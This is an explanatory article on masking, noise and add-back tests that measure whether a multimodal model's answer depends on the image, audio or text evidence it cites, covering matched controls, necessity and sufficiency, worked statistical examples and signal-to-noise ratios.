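# Masking and noise tests of whether a model's answer depends on the evidence it cites

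## What it means for an answer to depend on the evidence it cites

Many AI models that answer questions about images, videos, recordings or documents can also cite evidence, meaning the part of the input that supports their answer, such as a region of a picture or a passage of text. The citation alone doesn't show whether the answer depended on that part. To test this, an experimenter removes the information in the cited part by overwriting it with a fixed fill such as black or silence (masking) or with random values (noise), then observes whether the answer changes. Such experiments are called removal tests.

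Suppose a user shows a video model a short clip of a baby and a dog, and asks what the baby does as the dog walks away at the start. The model correctly answers that the baby crawls to the dog, and cites a box around the baby on two frames as evidence. This example is adapted from *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026), which studies small video models. In the original, the model boxed the baby on three frames.

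Anyone who opens the two frames will find the baby inside the box. It is natural to conclude that the model got the answer from there. That conclusion runs together four separate questions:

1. Is the answer right?
2. Does the box show what the model's text claims it shows?
3. Does the answer depend on the box?
4. Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

An answer key shows whether the answer is right. In a grounding check, a person or an object detector (a program that finds named objects in pictures) compares the cited region with the model's description of it. Evidence dependence means that the answer, or the model's confidence in it, would change if the information in the cited region were absent. This is harder to test because someone has to create a situation that did not occur. Whether the written reasoning produced the answer is a separate question about the computation between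 input and output, which the text of the reasoning may or may not describe correctly.

### Why one yes does not settle the next question

A model can answer correctly but draw its box in the wrong place. A blind guess on a five-option question is right one time in five, and the box given with it may mark an irrelevant object, such as a sofa. In a less extreme case, the model has identified the right event but is bad at writing coordinates.

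A model can draw an accurate box around evidence that its answer doesn't depend on. For example, a model asked the colour of a bunch of bananas in a picture may answer "yellow" and draw a tight box around the fruit. The box will pass any grounding check, but the model might well give the same answer for a black picture or a picture of green bananas, because "yellow" is the likely answer from the question alone. The answer can also come from elsewhere in the input. If a street sign is legible in twenty frames of a video and the model cites two of them, the citation is accurate, but the model could have read the street name in any of the other eighteen.

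An answer can depend on the cited evidence even if the model didn't reach it through the reasoning it wrote. Suppose a model reads a photographed receipt, writes that the items cost 4.20 and 3.10, which add up to a total of 7.30, and cites the whole receipt. If we black out the receipt, the model can no longer give the total, so the answer depends on the cited evidence. But the total is also printed at the bottom of the receipt, so the model may have copied it instead of adding the prices.

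Among the four questions, dependence on the cited evidence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer or accurate grounding. A model that misreads a 1 on a price tag as a 7 gives a wrong answer that depends entirely on the tag it cites. A model may also draw a box labeled "the dog" around the baby, whose movement decides the answer. That box fails the grounding check, but blacking it out could still change the answer.

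### Tokens, reasoning chains and citations

A rough description of how a language model generates text helps explain how an answer can fail to depend on the evidence it cites. The model works on tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the sequence through many layers of computation, in which one position can use information from others. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process.

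A multimodal model takes in pictures and sound as tokens, as it does text. Usually a separate network, the encoder, divides a picture into small square patches and computes lists of numbers of the same length as those for words. These image tokens enter the sequence alongside the question's tokens. A video is usually reduced to a sample of still frames. The models that Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested receive sixteen, spread evenly over the clip. Systems often convert sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time, and the encoder then computes tokens for short slices of it. Documents are already text, except for scanned pages, which many systems treat as pictures.

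Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain, before they give an answer. In a grounded chain, each step comes with a citation. In the format that Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy use, each step consists of a sub-question, an intermediate answer, a time span, a box given by four coordinates, and a list of the earlier steps it builds on. For the clip of the baby, one step might contain the sub-question "Where is the baby?", the answer "On the floor", the time span, and the box.

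The model writes the four coordinates of that box as tokens, like any other word, because training has made them likely at that point in the text. In a chain of this kind, the video isn't cropped to the box, and the later computation isn't confined to it. When the model reaches its final answer, it can still use the image tokens of all sixteen frames and the words of the question. Some systems do cut out the cited region and feed it back in as a new image, but the full picture usually remains available to them too. The box could mark what the answer depends on, or it could equally be an apt label that the model produced alongside an answer it got some other way.

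The same machinery supplies a finer measure than the answer itself. Since the model assigns a probability to each token, an experimenter can compute how likely the model finds a complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the input and the tokens before it. For long answers the product becomes tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

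log p(answer) = log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …

This sum is the log-likelihood of the answer. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.4 and its log-likelihood, in natural logarithms, is about −0.92. If blacking out the cited box lowers the probability to 0.2, the log-likelihood falls by 0.69 to about −1.61. The model may still give the same answer if no other answer is now more likely, even though the answer's probability has halved. The definition of evidence dependence includes the model's confidence to capture such changes.

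### Faithful and plausible explanations

A citation works as a small explanation of an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that they think researchers too often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an unconvincing one would at least put the judge on guard.

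Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do well by trusting the answers with highlighted words, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They add that a test should not rely on correct answers supplied by people, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do.

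The grounding check doesn't fit neatly under either plausibility or faithfulness. It demands more than plausibility because it compares the model's description with the actual input, which a program can do, but it doesn't test how the model got its answer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy draw the contrast by saying that a grounded chain is supposed to be both verifiable and faithful. A detector can check the first property. Faithfulness concerns the model's computation, but it has at least one consequence that an experimenter can observe from outside. If the answer rests on the cited evidence, removing that evidence should affect the answer more than an equal edit elsewhere does. This consequence is evidence dependence, and it is weaker than faithfulness as a whole. In the receipt example, the answer depends on the cited evidence, but the model's story about addition may still be false.

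Dependence on evidence also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because every explanation simplifies the model's real process and a critic can always find an input where the two differ. The same applies to citations. An answer whose probability falls from 0.40 to 0.38 when the cited box is blacked out depends on that box less than an answer whose probability falls from 0.40 to 0.01.

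### From occlusion maps to the model's own citations

Researchers were removing parts of an input to find out what a model uses before any model cited evidence. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier, a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, was locating the object or just using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A plot of these values over the picture is called an occlusion map, and its values are low where the square hides something the classifier uses. One of their pictures shows a pomeranian and a ball. When the square covers the dog's face but leaves the ball in view, the most probable label changes to "tennis ball". A later survey, Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution*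 (2026), writes the importance of a patch as f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model's score for the class, x is the picture and x′ is the same picture with the patch replaced. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant from 2014 that replaces the grey square with a patch of random pixel values.

For text, the corresponding operation is erasure. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, deleted single words from a sentence and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They did the same with parts of the network's internal representation, and they also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the model's decision. When a model did better without a word, the word had made the prediction worse, and they used such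 cases to diagnose errors. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, later grouped together 26 explanation methods based on removal. They distinguish the methods by how they remove a part of the input, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarize the influence of each part.

Occlusion maps were first used for exploration. The experimenter moves a grey square over every position because they do not know in advance which parts are important. Researchers later also used erasure to test existing claims about which parts matter. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a heat map over a sentence is a claim that some words matter more to the model's decision than others. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-ranked words should change the decision, and erasing the lowest-ranked words should not. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such heat maps assume that the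 parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. The assumption fails for the street sign that appears in twenty frames, because the effect of hiding one frame depends on whether the others are visible.

When a model writes its own citations, the claim under test is part of its output. The experimenter can remove the exact region the model cited, without needing a separate explanation method or human labels for where the evidence is. The output has also changed from a score for one of a fixed set of classes to free text, possibly with a new reasoning chain on each run.

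### When dependence matters to the person checking

People who check a model's answers against its citations do not always need to know whether the answers depend on the cited evidence. If a lawyer asks which year a contract ends and the model cites the clause that states the year, she can read the clause and establish the year herself. How the model arrived at its answer then hardly matters.

It is different when the cited evidence does not settle the question on its own. A box around a baby in two still frames confirms that there is a baby, but not that the baby crawls to the dog. Similarly, a box around a shadow on a chest X-ray confirms the shadow but not the diagnosis. If the user trusts the rest of the answer because she has checked the boxed evidence, her trust makes sense only if the rest of the answer depended at least partly on that evidence.

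Dependence also matters to anyone who checks a sample of answers to decide whether to trust the rest. Suppose the X-ray model always boxes the shadow correctly but bases its diagnosis on a marker that one hospital prints on the films of its sickest patients. An auditor at that hospital would find correct answers and correct boxes however many films she checked. At a hospital without the marker, the boxes might be just as good but the diagnoses worthless. If she had blacked out the shadow on the original films and the diagnosis had stayed the same, she would have had reason to ask what else the model was using.

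## The argument from removing evidence to depending on it

Suppose the auditor blacks out the shadow on an X-ray and the diagnosis does change. It is natural to conclude that the diagnosis depended on the shadow, but the conclusion needs three premises:

1. The edit removes the information in the cited part.
2. The edit disturbs nothing else that bears on the answer.
3. The answer, or the model's confidence in it, changes by more than chance.

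Therefore, the original answer depended on the information in the cited part.

If the information is still there after the edit, its loss can't explain a change in the model's answer. For example, if the auditor draws a translucent smear and a radiologist could still see the shadow through it, a new diagnosis shows only that smears affect the model. Whoever runs the test also has to decide what counts as removing a part. Sarpong and Commey list several conventions, such as setting the part to zero, to its average over a population, or to a value drawn from the training data, and the choice can change the result.

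The edit must remove the evidence without disturbing anything else. A black rectangle over a lung adds a strange object to a chest image, and it may also hide the edge of a rib that the model was using. Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026) state in *Does Location Matter?* that deleting a span of a sound recording amounts to removing the evidence only if that span is the only causal channel the edit disturbs.

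A diagnosis can change by chance, because a model that samples its tokens at random can give two different diagnoses for the same unaltered film. Experimenters can avoid this by always taking the most probable token, or by comparing probabilities instead of written answers. Chance also affects which films end up in the sample, so a handful of changed diagnoses is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

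If the diagnosis stays the same when the shadow is removed, it may still have depended on the shadow originally, because the model may have found the same information elsewhere once the shadow was gone. An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't depend on the evidence only if nothing else could have replaced that evidence, and often something else could. *Cited but Unused* (2026), a study of systems that answer from retrieved passages, argues that deleting a passage only weakly distinguishes answers that came from the passage from answers that came from the model's memory.

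A model's own account of what evidence it needs can be wrong, so asking the model can't replace the experiment. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) covers ten models that received only the text or only the picture from an input containing both. The models systematically underestimated how much restoring the missing half would matter.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Evidence is necessary for a model's answer if removing only that evidence changes the answer. It is sufficient if the model gives the same answer with that evidence but without the rest of the relevant input. Both properties are defined for a particular model and input. For example, a clause may be necessary for an answer about one contract even though a different clause could support the same answer about another contract.

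A removal test checks whether the evidence is necessary for the answer. Evidence dependence is a graded form of necessity because it also counts a loss of confidence. Khalooei and Sabokrou connect the flip rate to the probability of necessity, a quantity from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In their setting, this is the probability that removing laughter changes a correct "yes" to "no" on a question such as "is there a sound of laughter in the audio?" Its counterpart, the probability of sufficiency, is the probability that inserting laughter changes a correct "no" to "yes".

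DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two ideas into scores for text. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the snippets, called rationales, that support the right answer. The scores apply to the rationales that a model or an explanation method picks out. Let x be the whole input, r the rationale, and j the class that the model predicts from the whole input. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that the model gives to class j. Then:

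comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.40 without the rationale, and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so much of the model's confidence depended on the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the model lost little confidence when it saw only the rationale. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, when the model becomes more confident without the rationale, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale really was the reason for the prediction.

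Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy describe their masking test for video as a comprehensiveness test, and they don't test sufficiency. A sufficiency test would be awkward with their citations because, on one of their two benchmarks, the cited boxes cover about 4% of the pixels in the sampled frames. Blacking out the other 96% would leave an input very unlike ordinary video.

### Sufficient without being necessary

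When an answer has two possible sources, each can be sufficient without being necessary. In an invented example, a model answers questions from a folder of documents. One question asks for the date of a meeting, which appears in both an email and a calendar entry. Another asks for the total of a dollar invoice in euros, which requires both the invoice and a bank letter giving the exchange rate. The table shows what an ideal reader would answer with some of the relevant documents missing.

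| Relevant documents left in the folder | Meeting date (email, calendar) | Total in euros (invoice, bank letter) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | correct | correct |
| Only one of the two | correct | wrong |
| Neither | wrong | wrong |

If we remove the email, the model still gives the correct date, so the email isn't necessary. If we start with neither source and add the email, the model gives the correct date again, so the email is sufficient. For the total in euros, the invoice is necessary but not sufficient. The model no longer gives the correct total when we remove the invoice, and adding the invoice to a folder without the bank letter doesn't fix this.

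*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments on the internals of neural networks, makes the same point with logic gates. In an OR gate, either component is enough, so corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one does. An AND gate needs both, so corrupting either has an effect, but restoring only one does nothing. An experimenter who runs only one kind of test will therefore miss some of the components that matter, and which ones they miss depends on how the components combine. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) gives an arithmetic example in which the output is the product of two signals. Setting one signal back to zero removes the effect, but switching that signal on alone doesn't produce it.

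### Adding the evidence back

An add-back test starts with an input that lacks the evidence, restores the evidence, and checks whether the answer appears. Khalooei and Sabokrou took audio clips that lacked a given sound, where the model had correctly answered "no" when asked about it. They mixed in a real example of the sound at matched loudness and asked again. Qwen2-Audio changed 73.1% of its answers to "yes".

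In the removal test on the same model, by contrast, silencing the stretch of audio that best matched the sound flipped only 3.3% of the correct "yes" answers in the stronger of two settings. Redundant evidence could explain some of this, since many sounds last longer than the silenced stretch. But Qwen2-Audio also leans heavily towards "yes", giving it an average probability of about 0.93 when asked the question with no audio. It may therefore be much easier to push the model to "yes" than to "no". For this reason, an add-back test needs its own comparison, such as mixing in an unrelated sound at the same loudness.

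Other experimenters restore the evidence inside the model. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses questions that a model gets right with a clean photo and wrong with a degraded one. While the model processes the degraded photo, the experimenters set selected image tokens back to the values they had for the clean photo and count a repair only if the correct answer returns. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses a uniform grey picture as the input without evidence and keeps only questions that the model then gets wrong, since there is no correct answer to recover if the model never lost it.

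A successful add-back doesn't show that the model normally uses the restored part. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the experimenters gave a model an image of pure noise and restored what its text tokens had picked up from the original picture. This was enough to recover the correct answer even in tasks where the model normally takes the information straight from the image tokens. Because the noise contained no competing signal, information that usually plays a minor part could determine the answer by itself.

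Add-back tests are still useful because they don't share the main weakness of removal tests, which is that almost any damage can break a correct answer. Few kinds of damage will produce a correct answer. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, use both tests on attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in the text. They point out that the effect of removal alone can reflect only disruption, whereas recovery shows a controlled change towards a particular answer. They add that a successful recovery doesn't prove that the restored heads could produce that answer without the rest of the network.

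### The matched control

No mask strictly meets the requirement that the edit disturb nothing else, because every mask replaces what it removes with something. Experimenters therefore add a matched control, which is the same edit, of the same size, applied to a part of the input that the model did not cite. The gap is the flip rate under the evidence edit minus the flip rate under the control. The control makes the requirement easier to meet, because the edit may have side effects as long as the control has them to the same degree.

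*Look at Where You Think* (2026) tested a model with four billion parameters on 524 questions about pictures. The model answered 37.0% correctly when the evidence was masked. In the control, which masked an equal area elsewhere, it answered 59.2% correctly, only 1.1 points below its accuracy on the original pictures. Masking the evidence also reduced accuracy most when the evidence regions were smallest, which is hard to explain by the size of the masked area.

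The control matters much more in Khalooei and Sabokrou's results for another model, Audio Flamingo 3. Silencing the stretch that best matched the sound flipped 62.5% of the correct "yes" answers, while silencing a random stretch of the same length flipped 41.5%. The 21-point gap suggests weaker dependence than the 62.5% would on its own. The true difference may be larger, since a random stretch of up to four seconds in a clip of about ten seconds will often overlap the evidence, so the control removes some of it too.

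The same problem occurs with text. One ERASER dataset asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and its inputs are only about 16 tokens long. Words selected using the model's attention weights, a common form of explanation, had a comprehensiveness score of 0.105. When DeYoung and colleagues removed randomly chosen tokens instead, the score was still 0.081, so little of the 0.105 can be credited to the choice of words. LIME, which estimates each word's importance by running the model on many altered versions of the text, scored 0.437, far more than removing random words can explain.

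A control can also show that the supposed effect would have happened anyway. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), experimenters planted four words from a model's own answer in a passage and reran the model to see whether it would now cite that passage. Because the model had written those words in the first place, they reappeared in 60–74% of the answers even when the experimenters planted nothing. Counting only the runs in which the planted words reappeared would therefore overstate the effect of planting them.

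A control edit is often an unfair comparison even when it is the same size as the tested edit. Deleting one instrument or voice from a recording makes the whole recording quieter, so *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) repeats its analysis with every edited version restored to the original loudness. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) notes that, for edits inside a model, a control with the same number of edited units can still inflate the effect, because the tested units may contribute more than an average unit does.

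The gap also depends on what the control box covers. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy test models on NExT-QA, which has videos of real scenes, and CLEVRER, which has computer-generated videos of colliding objects. A randomly placed box in a CLEVRER video mostly covers empty floor. One model had a gap of 3.0 points on CLEVRER, but on questions where the control box covered another object, the gap fell to 0.7 points and was not distinguishable from zero. This model's boxes mostly missed the objects it named. Its 3.0-point gap was evidence that objects matter more than the floor, but it showed very little about the model's citations. For medical images, *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) avoids this problem in one of its tasks by masking a highlighted region that is not the answer as the control.

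Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Changes*, replace a short sound in a clip, such as a bark, with either a sound of a different class or another recording of the same class. The same-class replacement serves as a control, because both edits rewrite the same stretch of audio by the same procedure, but only the change of class alters the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B changed 73% of its answers when the class changed and 12% when it stayed the same. Because the test replaces the sound rather than removing it, it shows that the answer follows the sound's class, which is slightly different from showing that the answer changes when the sound is absent. In a related comparison for text, West, Quirk and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Factually Grounded Content Transfer with Factual Ablation*, gave a model a relevant and a less relevant document and checked whether it assigned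 a higher probability to the same output with the relevant one.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 200 questions correctly. We rerun the model on each question, once with the cited evidence masked and once with an equal area masked elsewhere.

| | Wrong under the control | Still correct under the control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong under the evidence mask | 10 | 20 | 30 |
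| Still correct under the evidence mask | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The evidence mask flips 30 of the 200 answers, or 15%. The control flips 18, or 9%. The gap is 6 percentage points.

The 10 answers that flip under both edits add equally to the two rates, so they don't affect the gap between them. They may belong to questions that the model could barely answer, where any black box was enough to change the answer. The gap comes entirely from the answers that flip under only one edit: (20 − 8) / 200 = 6%. The 8 answers that flip only under the control changed even though the control boxes didn't cover the cited evidence. Some of the 20 answers that flip only under the evidence mask probably also changed for reasons unrelated to that evidence.

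The comparison is paired because both edits apply to the same questions. If we had used 200 questions for the evidence mask and 200 different ones for the control, one set might have been easier, which would have affected the gap between the two rates. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. With two separate sets and the same rates of 15% and 9%, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −0.3 to 12.3 points, which includes zero. With the paired counts, the interval is about 0.9 to 11.1 points. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) also uses a paired comparison, hiding equal-sized cells of a picture from selected attention heads so that the general effects of masking cancel within each item.

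Researchers usually get the interval from a bootstrap. They draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some questions repeat and others are left out. They keep each question's results under both edits together. They compute the gap for this sample, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps. This range shows how much the gap would vary with a different set of similar questions.

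When one question yields several answers, the bootstrap has to resample questions rather than single answers. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy split each five-option question in NExT-QA into five yes/no items, so 999 questions become 4,995 items. A mask that hides the only person in a video may change several of the five answers, and a bootstrap that treated them as independent would give too narrow an interval. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore resample the items of a question together. Resampling in groups may still miss some links between items. Wang and colleagues resample whole clips, but their 600 clips use only 458 background recordings, so some clips have the same background.

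The flip rate under the evidence mask is worth reporting next to the gap, because the gap can never exceed it. In the example, even a control that flipped no answers would have left a gap of only 15 points. This helps when a gap is tiny and a critic suspects that the control was too harsh. On NExT-QA, masking the boxes that the models cited flipped 2.3% of the correct answers, with an interval up to 2.6%, so no choice of control could have produced a large gap. But this limit applies only to this edit, and masking the same object in every frame might flip many more answers.

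### What a blind test adds

In a blind test, the model gets a black video, a blank picture or a silent recording. If it still gives the same answer, it can do so from the question alone, and masking a small box should have little effect. A blind test therefore helps to interpret a small gap between masking the cited boxes and the control. On NExT-QA, a black video flipped 29% of the correct answers, so most of them didn't need the video. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy then looked only at the answers that flipped, and masking the cited boxes changed 4.5% of these, against 3.9% for the control. The small gap therefore wasn't just a result of answers that didn't need the video.

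Khalooei and Sabokrou found that silencing the whole clip flipped every correct "yes" from Audio Flamingo 3, but only 10.8% of those from Qwen2-Audio. This blind test removes far more sound than silencing a short stretch, so the effects of the two can't be compared directly. Using only the effect of silencing random stretches, they estimated that Qwen2-Audio's probability of "yes" should fall by 0.067 when the whole clip is silenced. It actually fell by 0.071, so the larger effect of full silence was almost entirely due to the amount of sound removed.

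A local mask can flip more answers than a blank input, even though the blank input removes everything the mask removes and more, because parts of an input can mislead. *PURE* (2026), a benchmark for deciding whether records refer to the same item, tests models with and without the titles of the listings. On one task, removing the titles raised accuracy for all ten models, by an average of 8.2 points. If we mask the evidence that supports the right answer but leave a misleading part in view, the model may follow the misleading part. A blank input removes both, and the model may fall back on a guess that happens to be right.

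Lucky guesses are common when there are few options. In the study by Wang and colleagues, each question had two possible answers, and silencing the whole clip changed 43–46% of the models' answers, about as many as guessing would change. Replacing just the relevant sound with one of a different class changed 65–73%. The replacement test has somewhat of an advantage in this comparison, because the new sound is evidence for the other answer.

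Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's results on CLEVRER show the same thing with plain removal. Blacking out the decisive objects throughout the video flipped 56% of the correct answers, while blacking out the entire video flipped 49%. By their figures, about 1,900 of the roughly 5,000 answers that flipped when only the objects were blacked out did not flip when the entire video was.

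## How masking and noise remove information

Most edits remove only some of the information in the cited part. Suppose an experimenter paints a black box over the baby in each of the two cited frames. The boxes hide her face and limbs but still show where she was, how large she looked and which way she moved between the frames. If the boxes move towards the dog, a model could work out the answer from that alone.

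### Overwriting the content

A constant fill, such as black or mid-grey, gives every pixel in a region the same value. This removes the colour, texture and detail inside the region but leaves its position, size and outline. The outline reveals more about an object when the mask follows the object's edge closely. A mask cut along the edge of a cat leaves a cat-shaped hole, while a rectangular mask shows only the cat's rough proportions. On a scanned receipt, a black bar over a price still shows roughly how many digits the price has.

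*Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (Chen, Xiao and Tang, 2026) uses masks to estimate how much a model relies on each kind of input. In charts, it masks the axis labels, the legend, the values in the cells or the plotted elements. Each mask removes different information. Without axis labels, for example, a model can still see which bar is tallest but not what value it represents.

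A mean fill uses an average colour instead of black or grey. The average may come from the training data, the whole picture or the region itself. If we fill a box around a bunch of bananas with the box's own average colour, the box is still yellowish, so the fill is no use for testing a question about the colour of the bananas. An average over the training data removes the yellow. It is also closer to a blank input, because many image encoders subtract an average pixel value before they process a picture, which turns the average grey into zero and black into a negative number.

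Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. It erases small print and fine texture but leaves large shapes and colours, so a blurred traffic light may still show which lamp is lit. A blur wide enough to hide the lamp also mixes in colours from outside the region.

Audio is usually masked with silence, meaning the samples are set to zero. This removes every sound in the stretch, including sounds the model did not cite. If a dog barks while someone is speaking, silencing the bark removes the words as well. The recording's length and the timing of everything else stay the same. *Pardon?* (2026), which studies spoken questions that have become unanswerable, locates the words of the answer in the recording and replaces them with silence or white noise. The gap still shows how long the missing words were. Silence isn't necessarily neutral, since *When Silence Matters*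 (2025) found that it disrupted audio models' reasoning about text as much as synthetic noise did.

### Deleting tokens and blocking attention

Deleting a sentence shortens the document and leaves no sign that anything is missing, unless a later sentence refers back to the deleted one. Replacing each word with a placeholder preserves the document's length and the position of the remaining text. Chen and colleagues use both methods on text that a program has recognized in a picture. The letters are still visible in the picture, so a model that can read them there may not need the recognized text. When Chen and colleagues mask the question, they hide the content words and keep the stop words, such as "the" and "of", so the question keeps its form.

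Cutting a stretch out of a recording joins the parts on either side, which may leave an abrupt jump between them. It also moves everything after the cut earlier, which matters if the question is about timing.

With pictures and video, an experimenter can delete tokens instead of painting over pixels. Chen and colleagues remove the tokens of selected image regions or video frames just before the model combines them with the text. By then the encoder has usually mixed information between patches, so a token for the carpet next to a baby may also contain information about the baby. Painting over the baby avoids this because the encoder never receives those pixels.

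Attention masking leaves the cited tokens in the sequence but prevents other positions from using them. Attention is a weighted sum in which each position draws on the ones before it, and the experimenter sets the weights on the cited tokens to zero. If they do this only for the position where the model writes its answer, the information can still reach the answer indirectly. A question token may absorb it in an early layer, and the answer may then draw on that token in a later layer. To prevent this, the experimenter has to block the cited tokens for all other positions in every layer. Even then, any information the encoder has already spread to neighbouring tokens remains.

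One token can also hold information about several things. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) describes a method that masks audio positions to stop models from reporting sounds that aren't there. For each suspect sound, it masks the positions that receive the most attention, except those also needed to identify sounds that seem to be in the audio.

### Rearranging the content or putting in something else

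To shuffle patches, an experimenter cuts a region of an image into small squares and puts them back in random order. This keeps every pixel, along with the colours, the textures and any object smaller than a square, but loses their arrangement. It removes the answer to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" but not to "Is there any grass?". Similarly, shuffling the frames of a video hides whether a door is opening or closing but not that there is a door, and shuffling the words of a contract keeps all its names and dates.

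Inpainting fills the region with whatever a program predicts from the surroundings. The result looks natural and has no telltale outline. But if the surroundings suggest what the object was, the program may paint it back in. For example, it will quite likely draw a plate in a hole between a knife and a fork. It may also draw something that wasn't in the original image and that supports a different answer.

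Content from another example has the texture and statistics of real data, but it can also support a different answer. *Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (2026), which studies faulty and altered recordings rather than citations, replaces seconds 70 to 90 of each sensor recording with the same seconds of the next one. Every value in the edited recording is a real measurement, and only the two joins break the physical pattern. In a removal test, this swap erases the original evidence completely but gives the model new evidence in its place.

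### Additive noise and replacement noise in a linear example

Additive noise keeps the original signal in the input, while replacement noise preserves only the region's position and size. The difference is easy to compute for a model that takes a single number x, gives it a score of 2x − 4, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. For x = 3 the score is 2, so the answer is "yes". The answer is "no" when x is 2 or less.

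If we mask x by setting it to 0, the score is −4 and the answer is always "no". If we add normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to the original value of 3, the answer flips only when the noise is below −1, about 16% of the time. If we replace x with the noise, the answer stays "yes" only when the noise is above 2, so it flips about 98% of the time.

| Edit | x after the edit | Average score | How often the answer flips |
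|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | – |
| Masking | 0 | −4 | 100% |
| Additive noise | 3 + noise | 2 | 16% |
| Replacement noise | noise | −4 | 98% |

Additive noise leaves the average score unchanged and only spreads the scores around it. Replacement noise shifts the average to the same value as masking does, so it acts like a mask with random variation.

Increasing the standard deviation also affects the two kinds of noise differently. Additive noise flips the answer 31% of the time at a standard deviation of 2 and 40% of the time at 4. The rate never reaches 50%, because the noise is as likely to raise x as to lower it. Replacement noise flips the answer less often as its standard deviation grows, because more of the random numbers land above 2. At a standard deviation of 2, it flips the answer 84% of the time.

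In this example the score depends only on x, yet adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 would leave the answer unchanged in five out of six runs. An experimenter who uses additive noise therefore needs many random draws, or a finer measure than whether the answer changes.

Real models aren't linear, so additive noise can also shift their average score. If a score contained x² instead of 2x, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would raise that term from 9 to an average of 10. The basic contrast still holds, because the model can recover the original value only from an input that still contains it.

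### Signal-to-noise ratio

The strength of additive noise only means something relative to the signal. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

Power here is the average of the squared values. The signal has 100 times the power of the noise at 20 dB, the same power at 0 dB, and one hundredth of the power at −20 dB. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, noise at −20 dB has ten times the amplitude of the signal.

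A constant offset can distort the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a sensor's readings vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Their average square is 101, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives a ratio of about 20 dB. That suggests mild noise, even though the noise is as large as the variation that carries the information. *Timesynth* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts of health signals, avoids this problem by subtracting the signal's mean before computing its power, which would give 0 dB for this sensor. Pixel values have the same problem because they are never negative and so have a large average.

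A signal-to-noise ratio calculated over a whole recording can also be wrong for a short stretch of it. If a cough has a tenth of the recording's average power, a ratio of 0 dB for the whole recording is −10 dB for the cough. To obscure a cited stretch to a known degree, the experimenter has to set the noise level by the power of that stretch.

Some experimenters blend a picture with noise and report the percentage of each. A mix of 25% image and 75% noise keeps the image at a quarter of its original contrast. If the image and the noise have equal variance before mixing, the ratio of their powers in the mix is 0.25² / 0.75² = 1/9, or about −9.5 dB. But the noise differs from pixel to pixel, while the image often doesn't. Averaging over a patch of 100 pixels of the same colour reduces the power of independent noise by a factor of 100, which adds 20 dB and brings the patch to about 10.5 dB.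 A large shape can therefore be easy to recover even when each pixel is mostly noise.

### Noise and masking at increasing doses

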